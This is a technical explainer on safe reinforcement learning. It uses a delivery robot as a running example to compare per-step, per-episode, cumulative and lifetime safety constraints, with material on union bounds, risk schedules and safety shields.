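# Safety constraints over an agent's whole deployment versus per-episode constraints in reinforcement learning

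## Reinforcement learning under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well, without being told the correct action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a measure of harm and sets a limit on it. The limit can apply to a single run of the task or to everything the system does during its years in service, and meeting one limit doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A robot that stays within its limit on every run may still do too much harm over thousands of runs, while a robot that stays within a limit on total harm may do most of that harm in one run.

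### Agents, episodes and resets

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and battery. At each time step t, the agent observes the state s_t, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase total reward. The standard model of this interaction, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

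One example is a delivery robot, a small wheeled vehicle that carries parcels from a depot to addresses in one town. Its state includes its position, speed and battery charge, the weight of the parcel, and the positions of people nearby. Once a second it chooses a speed and a steering angle. It earns a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel, minus a small penalty for each second on the way. Each delivery is one episode, a run from a start state to an end, and lasts at most H = 1,800 steps, or half an hour. The owner expects 10,000 deliveries from the robot before retiring it.

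*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally describes the reset between episodes as drawing a new start state from a fixed distribution, so each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. This is true in a simulator but only partly true for a robot on the street. The robot returns to the depot and recharges, but the reset doesn't undo wear on its motor or heal a pedestrian it has injured.

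Some tasks have no natural episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives traffic control and data-centre cooling as examples, and researchers call these continuing tasks. The modeller can often choose whether to describe a task as episodic or continuing. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that balances a pole. One can treat each attempt as an episode that ends when the pole falls, or treat the whole history as one continuing task with a penalty at every fall. The sum of rewards in a continuing task may be infinite, so researchers usually discount the future, multiplying a reward by another factor of γ, a number below 1, for each step before it arrives. Discounting harm in the same way gives distant accidents very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision 1,000 steps ahead weighs about 0.00004 times as much as a collision now, even though a single delivery takes more than 1,000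 steps.

### The constrained problem

To limit harm, one first has to count it. The safety cost g(s_t, a_t) is a number attached to each step. For the delivery robot it is 1 at a step where the robot hits a person or an object and 0 otherwise. The model that combines reward with safety cost is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the notation of Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π has two totals over an episode of H steps:

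J_r(π) = E[ r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

J_g(π) = E[ g(s_1, a_1) + … + g(s_H, a_H) ]

The problem is then to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ b, where b is the safety threshold. For the robot, let b = 0.001, which allows one collision per thousand deliveries on average.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts seven common ways to write a safety constraint and lists a limit on expected cost among the most popular. It is popular partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so methods built for one carry over to the other.

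The E in the constraint stands for expectation, the average over all the ways an episode could go. The same policy on the same street produces different episodes because pedestrians move unpredictably and the policy may choose actions at random. The constraint limits the average cost of those episodes, but not the cost of any single one. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

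They also looked for the effect in trained systems, running the final policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget of 25. The average cost of each policy's worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The gap between mean and worst case doesn't explain all of this, since most of these policies also broke the mean limit. The clearest example of the gap is constrained policy optimization on one of the tasks, where the mean cost was 19, within budget, but the worst ten episodes averaged 139. That policy also hardly did the task, earning a reward of 2.9 when three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

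Averaging can also hide high expected costs partway through an episode. The CMDP evaluates expected cost only from the start state, as Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose the delivery robot usually takes empty streets and occasionally ends up in a crowded market. Because the market is rare, the expected cost of the whole delivery, measured from the depot, may be well under b. Once the robot is in the market, its expected cost from there on may be far above b, and the constraint does not separately limit that cost. Gan and Mandal propose a much stronger constraint, which bounds the expected remaining cost after every history the robot can reach. In an ordinary CMDP, a policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal, but under their constraint the best policy may also have to take into account how the robot got there.

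### Training, testing and deployment

Training is the phase when the policy changes. Engineers prefer to train in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody, or offline, on a fixed set of records from an earlier controller. In testing, they run the finished policy for a number of episodes and record the rewards and costs. Deployment covers everything the agent does in the real environment, including any learning there, until its owner retires it.

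Tests can easily miss rare harm. Suppose b allows one collision per thousand deliveries, but the robot collides in one out of a hundred, with each delivery independent of the others. A trial of 100 deliveries will still pass without a collision about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100), so a clean record is weak evidence that the robot meets the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also used 100 episodes per policy, which is more reasonable in their case because their simulated costs are frequent.

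Robots often have to keep learning after they leave the laboratory. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many real systems have no good simulator and no separate place to train, so the agent has to learn on the running system and behave safely while it does so. Real systems also change. Motors wear and pumps lose efficiency, usually without any sensor that measures the wear directly, so a policy that suited a delivery robot at delivery 100 may suit it less well at delivery 8,000. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot that keeps learning as it adapts to the home it cleans. Such an agent has no separate training and deployment phases, and they propose to evaluate it on the reward it collects over its whole lifetime. Safety cost can be counted the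 same way, because a collision does as much harm when the delivery robot is trying out a new route as at any other time.

It therefore matters when a safety guarantee holds. The survey by Wachi and colleagues records whether each algorithm has a proof of safety during training or only after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing. It lists neither kind of proof for constrained policy optimization and several other widely used methods.

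Resets also become scarce in deployment. Standard algorithms train over thousands or millions of trials, each from a fresh start. Sharma and colleagues report that benchmark tasks usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. They suggest that a person might reasonably intervene on a physical robot every few hours or every few days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. When they made interventions that rare, both ordinary algorithms and those designed for reset-free learning struggled, and often got stuck in one part of the environment. Even their benchmark keeps some outside resets, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes, so it doesn't show how well agents would learn with none.

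The delivery robot sits somewhere in between. It gets a partial reset at the depot after each parcel, and nothing resets the town.

### Lipschitz continuity, Gaussian processes and high-probability guarantees

No test programme covers every parcel weight, speed and street. To go from tested settings to untested ones, one needs an assumption about how fast safety can change between them, and the usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

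|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs. For example, if the robot has 0.4 collisions per thousand deliveries with a 5 kg parcel, and L is 0.2 per thousand per kilogram, then with 8 kg it has at most 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0 per thousand, exactly the limit b. The inequality allows steep slopes if L is large, but it rules out jumps. If the robot tips over at every kerb once the load passes 7 kg, and never below that, no finite L describes it.

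L gives only a worst case, whereas a Gaussian process is a statistical model that also uses the pattern in the data. It treats the unknown function, say the collision rate at each parcel weight, as a random curve. It requires an initial guess at the curve's average height and a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are related. With a typical kernel, nearby weights have similar rates, and the rate at one weight gives little information about the rate at a distant one. After N noisy measurements, the model gives an estimate μ(x) for every weight x and an uncertainty σ(x), the standard deviation of the function's value given those measurements. The uncertainty is small near tested weights and grows away from them. The confidence interval is μ(x) ± α · σ(x), where a larger multiplier α makes the interval wider and more cautious. Suppose the estimate at 6 kg is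 0.5 per thousand with an uncertainty of 0.1. With α = 4, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, entirely below the limit b. At 12 kg the estimate might be 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.3, so the top of the interval is 2.0, which is above b. A cautious operator would not send the robot out with that load, even though the estimate itself is below the limit.

The choice of α depends on how sure one wants to be. A high-probability guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Δ, where one picks the failure probability Δ in advance. Wachi and colleagues need their intervals to hold for every candidate setting and in every round of measurement at once, which requires a larger α. With 100 candidate settings and Δ = 0.05, their formula gives an α of about 4.0 in the first round and 5.0 by the tenth, compared with about 2 for a single 95% interval.

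Suppose an engineer can guarantee that J_g(π) ≤ 0.001 with probability at least 0.95. The 0.95 is the confidence that the robot's average collision rate is within the limit, not the chance that a delivery goes well. A robot exactly at the limit will still hit something about once in a thousand deliveries. The guarantee also allows up to a 5% chance that the rate is over the limit, and it doesn't bound by how much. The 0.95 holds only if the kernel and the value of L are right for the real robot.

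### Two questions about the delivery robot

Anyone who wants to put this robot on the street has to decide whether the safety limit applies to each episode or to the whole deployment. The phrase "lifetime safety" can mean either. Wachi and colleagues write of safety throughout the lifetime, meaning that J_g(π) ≤ b holds for each policy the agent uses, in every phase from learning to operation, which is still a limit per episode. An insurer or a town council would more likely mean a limit on the total harm or total risk of all 10,000 deliveries together, which a robot could exceed while meeting the per-episode limit.

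Another question is what the owner can infer about untested settings from the tested ones. The engineers will have tried certain weights on certain streets in certain weather, but the robot will spend most of its service life in other conditions. Is there good reason to think that its safety changes gradually between the tested conditions and those it will encounter, and how would the engineers know the rate?

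## What a safety limit can cover: a step, an episode or a lifetime

The owner of the delivery robot can limit its safety cost over one second of driving, one delivery or the robot's whole service life. The limit can apply to the expected cost or to the cost that actually occurs.

Number the deliveries k = 1 to N, with N = 10,000. The robot uses policy π_k on delivery k, and the policy may change from one delivery to the next as the robot learns. Write G_k for the safety cost that delivery k actually incurs, so that J_g(π_k) is the expected value of G_k. In this notation, eight common limits look like this:

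| Limit | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise | g(s_t, a_t) ≤ τ at every step t | No single step costs more than τ |
| Episode-wise, in expectation | J_g(π_k) ≤ b for every k | The policy used in each episode has an expected cost of at most b |
| Episode-wise, in probability | P(G_k > b) ≤ ξ for every k | In each episode, the chance that the actual cost exceeds b is at most ξ |
| Cumulative, with cancellation | Σ_k (J_g(π_k) − b) ≤ 0 | Excesses over b, minus shortfalls below b, come to zero or less |
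| Cumulative, without cancellation | Σ_k max(J_g(π_k) − b, 0) ≤ V | Excesses over b come to at most V, and shortfalls don't count |
| Lifetime budget | G_1 + … + G_N ≤ B | The actual cost of the whole deployment is at most B |
| Lifetime survival probability | μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T ≥ 1 − ε | The chance of no catastrophe in the whole deployment is at least 1 − ε |
| Long-run average | lim (1/N) Σ_k J_g(π_k) ≤ b as N → ∞ | Expected cost per episode averages at most b in the long run |

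In the survival limit, T is the number of steps in the whole deployment, and μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The owner picks τ, b, ξ, V, B and ε.

### Steps and episodes

A step-wise limit suits harm that is serious whenever it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which have to obey traffic rules at every moment. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of the chosen action. For the delivery robot, the mean cost is the chance of a collision in the next second, given the situation and the speed and steering angle it picks.

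To meet such a limit, an agent has to look ahead. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to another potentially unsafe one. They find these states by working backwards from the end of the episode. For example, a robot must slow down before it gets close to a blind corner, because at full speed neither braking nor steering would prevent a collision if a child stepped out.

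If each step has a cost of at most τ, an episode of H steps has a total cost of at most H · τ. A step-wise limit of b/H therefore guarantees an episode-wise limit of b. For the robot, b/H is 0.001/1,800, or about 0.00000056 collisions per second. An episode-wise limit of b does not guarantee a step-wise limit of b/H. Suppose the robot spends ten seconds crossing a busy road, with a collision chance of 0.00005 per second, and has no chance of a collision the rest of the way. Its expected cost for the episode is 0.0005, half of b, but the cost of each second on the road is about 90 times the step-wise limit.

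A limit on every step can be needlessly strict when only the total matters. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits on the whole episode for energy and resource use, and limits on each step for avoiding accidents and damage.

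One can also rewrite a limit on the actual cost of an episode as a step-wise limit with a moving threshold. The remaining budget is b minus the cost so far. Costs are never negative, so the remaining budget never rises, and it ends at zero or more exactly when no step costs more than what was left when that step began. Wachi and colleagues prove this equivalence in their survey, in a slightly more general form that includes discounting. *Saute RL* (2022) uses it by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can learn to be more careful as the budget runs down. The same argument works for a lifetime budget if the remainder carries over from one delivery to the next and doesn't refill at the depot.

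### Expected cost and actual cost

A limit on expected cost and a limit on the chance of exceeding b do not imply each other. Under the budget of 25 in Tetteh and Fleming's simulated tasks, a policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the rest would have a mean cost of 24.96, so it would meet the limit on expected cost but usually exceed the budget. Conversely, if one delivery in a thousand ends in a pile-up with 50 collisions and the rest have none, the chance of any collision is only 0.001, but the expected cost is 0.05, which is fifty times a limit of b = 0.001.

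Because collisions come in whole numbers, the chance of at least one collision is never greater than the expected number of collisions. If J_g(π_k) ≤ 0.001, the chance of any collision during a delivery is therefore at most one in a thousand. The survey applies the same inequality to limits on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode. Such limits are hard to optimise directly, so researchers often replace them with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

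Tetteh and Fleming prefer to limit the cost of the worst episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. This average is known as the conditional value at risk. It is at least as high as the average over all episodes, so a tail-safe policy also meets the limit in expectation. At most 10% of its episodes can exceed the budget, because if more did, all of the worst 10% would exceed it, and so would their average.

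Stricter limits may be impossible to meet on some tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods on a simulated navigation task with dense hazards, and none produced a policy that met the tail limit. As they penalised cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above about 130. On two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods met the tail limit without a collapse in reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit can be met only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

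### Letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones

An episode-wise limit in expectation implies the cumulative limit with cancellation, because if each episode's expected cost minus b is zero or less, so is the sum. The converse fails if, for example, the robot's expected cost alternates between 0 and 2b = 0.002. The excess and shortfall cancel after every second delivery, but half of the deliveries break the episode-wise limit. Without cancellation, the excesses add up to 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 over the robot's life. Wei and colleagues give a similar example in which costs alternate between −1 and +1 and anything above zero is a violation. After 100 episodes the cancelling total is 0, even though 50 episodes have violated the constraint.

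Xiong and colleagues warn that costs can also cancel within an episode, because low costs at other steps can offset a very large cost at one step. They therefore add up only the positive excesses at each step.

Researchers use different names for the total that allows cancellation and the total that doesn't. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls them weak and strong regret, while Wei and colleagues call them soft and hard violation. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the term "error cancellations", and notes that a bound on the total without cancellation implies a bound on the total with it, but not the reverse.

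With V = 0, the limit without cancellation is the same as the episode-wise one, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* explains that a learner with no prior knowledge can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once, which is the reason to allow a positive V. A small V still limits the number of bad episodes. If m episodes each exceed b by at least some margin e, their excesses add up to at least m · e, so m is at most V/e. With V = 0.5, at most 500 of the robot's deliveries can reach double the limit or more.

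Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that they do not consider cancellation safe in practical applications. Whether they are right depends on who bears the harm. One can rearrange the cancelling limit as

J_g(π_1) + … + J_g(π_N) ≤ N · b,

which is a limit on the expected cost of the whole deployment. The robot that alternates between 0 and 0.002 causes ten expected collisions in 10,000 deliveries, and so does a robot that stays at 0.001 throughout. An insurer who pays the same amount for every collision has no reason to prefer either of them. The people on the street during the bad deliveries do have a reason, because they face twice the permitted risk and get nothing in return for the safe deliveries made elsewhere.

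The order of the episodes also matters. If the cancelling limit has to hold only at the end, a robot can run up large excesses in its first months and make up for them later. If it has to hold after every delivery, the robot must build up a margin before it can exceed the limit on any one delivery. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes learning algorithms that follow a known, reliable policy in early episodes to build up a margin, then use it for riskier exploration later. An episode-wise limit rules this out because a margin from one episode cannot be carried over to the next.

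### Limits on the whole deployment

A limit of b on each episode's expected harm keeps the expected total over N episodes to at most N · b, but that may still be too much. For the robot, this total is ten collisions. If the town council will accept only five, a robot with an expected harm of exactly b on every delivery will exceed the council's limit in expectation. The engineers could lower b to B/N, where B is the council's limit, to keep the expected total within B. The actual total will vary around its expectation, so a limit on actual harm needs some further margin.

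*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) covers both per-episode limits and limits over all episodes. In its basic setting, the expected use of a resource in an episode must stay within a fixed capacity. Violations are measured by the average over all episodes so far, so low use in one episode can offset excess use in another. In its knapsack setting, the total use over all episodes must stay within a budget with high probability, and the learner has to stop once the budget runs out. A "knapsack" budget can also apply within each episode, as it does in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020). There, overspending ends the episode, and the next one starts with a full budget.

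A lifetime budget puts no separate limit on any one episode. With B = 10, the robot could hit ten people in a bus queue during one delivery, complete the other 9,999 deliveries without hitting anything, and still be within budget.

Some harm is so bad that whether it ever happens matters more than the total. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle. The agent tries to maximise the product μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T, where μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t given that none has happened earlier. This product equals the probability of getting through the whole deployment without a catastrophe, even when the risks at different steps depend on each other.

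The survival limit is equivalent to a lifetime budget of zero catastrophes that must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. It also limits the probability of a catastrophe in each episode to ε, because a catastrophe on any delivery is a catastrophe in the deployment. But a per-episode limit does not imply the same limit on the whole deployment. If every delivery has an independent 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the robot's chance of completing all 10,000 is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000. The probability of survival is also difficult to measure because, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes, one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, never its true probability.

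The long-run average is the weakest of these limits. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it alongside discounted totals as a standard way to limit expected cost. It is convenient for continuing tasks, where one averages over steps instead of episodes. But any finite amount of harm adds nothing to the average over an infinite run. Suppose the robot has one collision in each of its first 100 deliveries and none afterwards. Its average falls to 0.001 collisions per delivery after 100,000 deliveries, so it meets the long-run limit, but the owner will have retired it long before then.

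With catastrophes, the average can be even more misleading. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at each of T steps is 1/√T. The average chance per step goes to zero as T grows, but at T = 10,000 it is still 1%, and the agent is almost certain not to survive all 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero as the planned length of the deployment grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* notes, about the same kind of guarantee, that the limit is over planned lengths, not over time within a single deployment.

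### The two senses of lifetime safety

The method of Wachi and colleagues, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, takes its name from the episode-wise sense of "lifetime safety". For the delivery robot, the corresponding guarantee is

P( J_g(π_k) ≤ b for every k from 1 to N ) ≥ 1 − Δ.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee of the same form and explains that, with the stated probability over the randomness of the learning process, the limit holds for all the selected policies at once. The guarantee covers every delivery, but it applies the limit to each one separately instead of adding up costs over the robot's lifetime.

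A guarantee on the total, the other sense, would be

P( G_1 + … + G_N ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − Δ,

or a lower bound on the survival probability. The knapsack budget of Brantley and colleagues and the product of Plaut and colleagues are limits of this kind. Both include the learning period. Plaut and colleagues state explicitly that they multiply the chances the agent faces while it learns, rather than those of some final policy. So the two senses agree that training counts, and disagree about whether harm accumulates from one episode to the next.

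The robot with exactly b expected collisions on every delivery meets the episode-wise limit but exceeds the council's limit of five. A robot with four expected collisions on its first, untrained delivery and none after that stays within the council's limit, but its first delivery has 4,000 times the expected collisions that the episode-wise limit allows.

### Whether the episode is the right unit

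Li and colleagues argue that a limit on each episode is more practical than one on the cumulative total. In their example, each episode is a robot's walk from a starting point to an end point. A guarantee for every episode has a physical meaning, for example, that the robot suffers no damage while it learns to walk. They say a long-term limit across many episodes cannot capture this. The owner can also apply an episode-wise limit without knowing when the robot will retire.

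Their constraint does not rule out the harm in their example. It requires the expected reward of each episode's policy to stay above a threshold somewhat below a known baseline policy's expected reward, and with high probability this must hold in all episodes at once. Because the constraint applies to expected reward, a robot could satisfy it and still fall and break a leg in some episodes. The leg would also still be broken at the start of the next episode unless someone repaired it, so damage is an awkward example of a harm that can be assessed one episode at a time.

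A more general problem is that the designer often chooses where an episode begins and ends. Suppose the engineers count the trip to the customer and the trip back as two episodes, and keep b at 0.001. The robot does the same work on the same streets, but the permitted number of expected collisions, N · b, rises from 10 to 20. If they instead count a day of 20 deliveries as one episode, the permitted number falls to 0.5. If they adjusted b each time to keep the total the same, they would really be limiting the total. The value of b is little help in judging safety unless one also knows how long the episodes are and how many there will be.

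Harm can also persist after an episode reset. Plaut and colleagues observe that the theory of online reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent gets a reset at the start of each episode. The survey by Wachi and colleagues raises a related problem with assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. After a catastrophic action, the agent may be unable to return to earlier states.

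An episode-wise limit counts a death at the step where it occurs, so the objection that it treats a reset as undoing harm is weaker than it may seem. However, the limit has no way to make the robot more cautious on delivery 5,000 in response to harm it did on the previous 4,999.

A sensible rule is for a limit to cover the time until something repairs the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds until it reaches a charging station. The relevant period is the time between charges, however the designer defines an episode. The delivery robot recharges after every parcel, so for its battery the period is one episode, though for other kinds of harm the two may differ.

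A scratch on the robot's casing is cheap to repair, and two scratches cost about twice as much as one. The owner mainly wants to keep the repair bill down, so it matters little when the scratches happen, and a cumulative limit with cancellation is good enough. An episode-wise limit would also control the bill, but it might stop the robot from trying a narrow gate once to find out whether it fits.

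An episode-wise limit can fail to protect parts that wear out, because wear accumulates across episodes. Suppose the drive belt snaps after 50,000 hard stops, and the engineers allow six hard stops per delivery. The robot can obey that limit every time and still snap the belt on delivery 8,334, with over 1,600 deliveries to go. Brantley and colleagues mention limiting motor torque to control wear, which would slow the wear but not track how much has accumulated. The engineers need a limit of 50,000 stops over the life of the belt, with the count restarting when a mechanic fits a new one. Wear also complicates the episode-wise limit itself. If a worn belt lengthens the braking distance, J_g depends on the robot's history as well as its policy.

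No number of safe deliveries makes up for a fatal crash, and the owner would probably withdraw the robot after one, so the later deliveries that were supposed to bring down the average would never happen. The council would therefore want to limit the chance that the robot ever kills anyone. But a lifetime limit alone would allow the robot to concentrate the risk in one delivery. With ε = 0.01, it could drive once at full speed past a school gate, at a 1% risk of killing a child, if it were harmless on every other delivery. For deaths, it is therefore reasonable to set two limits, one on the lifetime risk to the town and a much smaller one on the risk in each episode or step, to protect whoever is near the robot at the time.

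## Adding up risk and harm over a deployment

A council that will accept at most a 1% chance of the delivery robot ever killing someone needs to know what that means for a single delivery. Let each delivery have a probability p of catastrophe, and let the deliveries be independent. The robot gets through one delivery with probability 1 − p and through all N with probability (1 − p)^N, so the lifetime risk is

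1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001, the lifetime risk is 63% after 1,000 deliveries and over 99.99% after 10,000. For the lifetime risk to stay at 1% over 10,000 deliveries, p has to be about one in a million.

When N · p is small, it closely approximates the lifetime risk. For example, if p is one in a million and N is 10,000, N · p is 1% and the exact risk is 0.995%.

### Faults that deliveries share

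Independence is a strong assumption, because every delivery uses the same motor, cameras and software. Suppose the braking software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a bug that causes a crash on every delivery, and that without the bug the robot never crashes. Judged before the robot starts work, each delivery still has a crash risk of 0.001. But the lifetime risk is also 0.001, because the robot will either crash on its first delivery or never crash.

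Most shared faults are less extreme. If one robot in ten is built with a weak sensor that gives it a 1% risk of crashing on each delivery, and the others have no risk, p is again 0.001. A robot with the weak sensor will almost certainly crash within 10,000 deliveries, so the lifetime risk is about 10%.

Dependence between deliveries can also make the lifetime risk higher than it would be under independence. If a software counter overflows exactly once in every 1,000 deliveries, at an unpredictable point, and the overflow causes a crash, then each delivery has a crash risk of 0.001 when judged in advance. The risk of at least one crash over the 1,000 deliveries is 100%, compared with 63% if the deliveries were independent.

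The union bound covers all these cases. If p_k is the risk on delivery k, then

P(catastrophe on at least one delivery) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.

The sum of the crash probabilities for each delivery is at least the probability of any crash, because it includes every outcome with a crash and counts those with several crashes more than once. If every delivery has the same risk p, the sum over N deliveries is N · p. With p = 0.001 and N = 10,000, this upper bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With p at one in a million, the bound is 1%. It holds even if the deliveries share faults, so the council can rely on the one-in-a-million limit without assuming that crashes are independent.

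The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N is exact even with shared faults if the engineers' p is the risk on each delivery given that no catastrophe has happened so far, because (1 − p)^N is then the product of survival chances that Plaut and colleagues use. With the braking bug, this conditional risk falls from 0.001 to zero after one safe delivery. A clean record is good evidence against a fault that would have appeared by now, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a child will step into the road tomorrow.

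### Splitting a lifetime risk among deliveries

If the robot has no retirement date, no constant independent risk is low enough. For any p above zero, (1 − p)^N goes to zero as N grows, so a catastrophe is certain in the end. Even at one in a million, the lifetime risk reaches 63% after a million deliveries. To keep the total at Δ forever, the risks have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One schedule that does this allows delivery k a risk of

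p_k = 6Δ / (π²k²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these risks add up to Δ, so the lifetime risk is at most Δ by the union bound.

With Δ = 1%, the schedule allows a risk of 0.6% on the first delivery, about 6 in 10 million on the hundredth and 6 in 100 billion on the ten-thousandth. The first 77 deliveries use more than 99% of the total allowed risk. From the 78th delivery on, the schedule allows less risk per delivery than an even split over 10,000 deliveries would. This is an odd way to limit physical risk, because the vehicle would have to become a hundred times safer each time its delivery count grew tenfold, and no mechanic can achieve that.

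This schedule works much better for statistical error. It is why the multiplier α in Wachi and colleagues' confidence intervals rises slowly. Between the first round of measurement and the tenth, the intervals become a hundred times less likely to fail but only a quarter wider. By round 10,000, α would be only about 7.3, up from 4.0 at the start.

A schedule that reduces risk more slowly may be enough for a robot with a limited life. If the risk on delivery k is 0.01/k and deliveries are independent, the risks have an infinite sum, so the robot is certain to fail eventually. But it would need around 10^30 deliveries to reach a 50% chance of failure. Its risk over 10,000 deliveries is about 9%, which is too high for the council whether or not the sum is infinite.

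In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a risk schedule into a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and can substitute another. They train a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid unsafe states. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action only if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state would be below a threshold ε_t with the backup policy in control from then on. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds must add up to no more than ε, the total risk the user accepts. Each threshold can be ε/T for an episode of T steps, or a term of a convergent series like the one above for an endless run.

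An ε of 1% for one delivery gives the robot a threshold of about 5.6 in a million per second. If the shield restarts with the same ε on every delivery, the council's 1% limit applies separately to each of the ten thousand deliveries. Limiting the risk to 1% over the whole deployment means dividing it over 18 million seconds, which gives a threshold of about 5.6 in 10 billion per second. A robot standing still on a pavement might not meet that, and the shield would then always block the task policy. The guarantee also depends on computing these probabilities correctly. It holds from the start of training if the environment's dynamics are fully known, but it is weaker and statistical if the shield has to learn them.

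When the risk allowed at each step is small, risk estimates must be very accurate. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring the risk of AI systems, divides an allowed failure probability δ evenly over three kinds of risk and T future steps, so the limit for each kind of risk at each step is δ/(3T). Each estimated risk must be below this limit by at least the estimate's calibration error. With δ = 1% and T = 10,000, the limit is about one in three million. If the calibration error is larger than that, even an estimated risk of zero fails this requirement.

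*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much data a union bound can require. Its safety filter adds a margin to a learned model's predictions to cover the model's errors. Keeping the total failure probability to 0.02 over 1,000 steps and two safety conditions requires each margin to fail with probability at most 0.00001. But 2,000 calibration samples can't establish a level below about 0.0005, which is fifty times too high, so the union bound guarantees nothing. The paper estimates that a single run of 1,000 steps would need 100,000 samples or more. A target for the robot's whole life would take far more testing.

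An even split also assigns some of the allowed risk to steps that don't need it. *CENTRY* describes it as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient, and allows for uneven shares when better information is available. The robot's one-in-a-million allowance for a delivery could all go to the ten seconds it spends crossing a busy road, at one in ten million per second. That is 180 times the even share, with the same total. The engineers would then have to show that the rest of the trip has practically no risk.

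### Adding up harm

The expected total is N · b collisions, whether they happen one at a time or all come from one bad sensor. The actual total is harder to control. When b is 0.0005, the expected total equals the council's limit of five, but if collisions are rare and independent, the actual total still has a 38% chance of exceeding five. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, the expected total must be about 2.6, which requires a b of 0.00026.

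If the deliveries may share faults, that calculation fails too. Markov's inequality still holds, so the chance of six or more collisions is at most the expected total divided by six. To keep this bound at or below 5%, the expected total can be at most 0.3, so b can be at most 0.00003. Not knowing how collisions depend on each other therefore means setting b almost nine times lower. The union bound is the same inequality with one collision in place of six.

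These calculations fix b before the robot starts. Since collisions can be counted, the alternative is to track how many are still allowed and adjust the robot's behaviour as that number falls.

### Putting the balance in the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) includes the remaining budget in the state. Once that budget drops below zero, a large penalty n replaces the usual task cost at each step. If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite total cost would have to stay within the budget with probability one.

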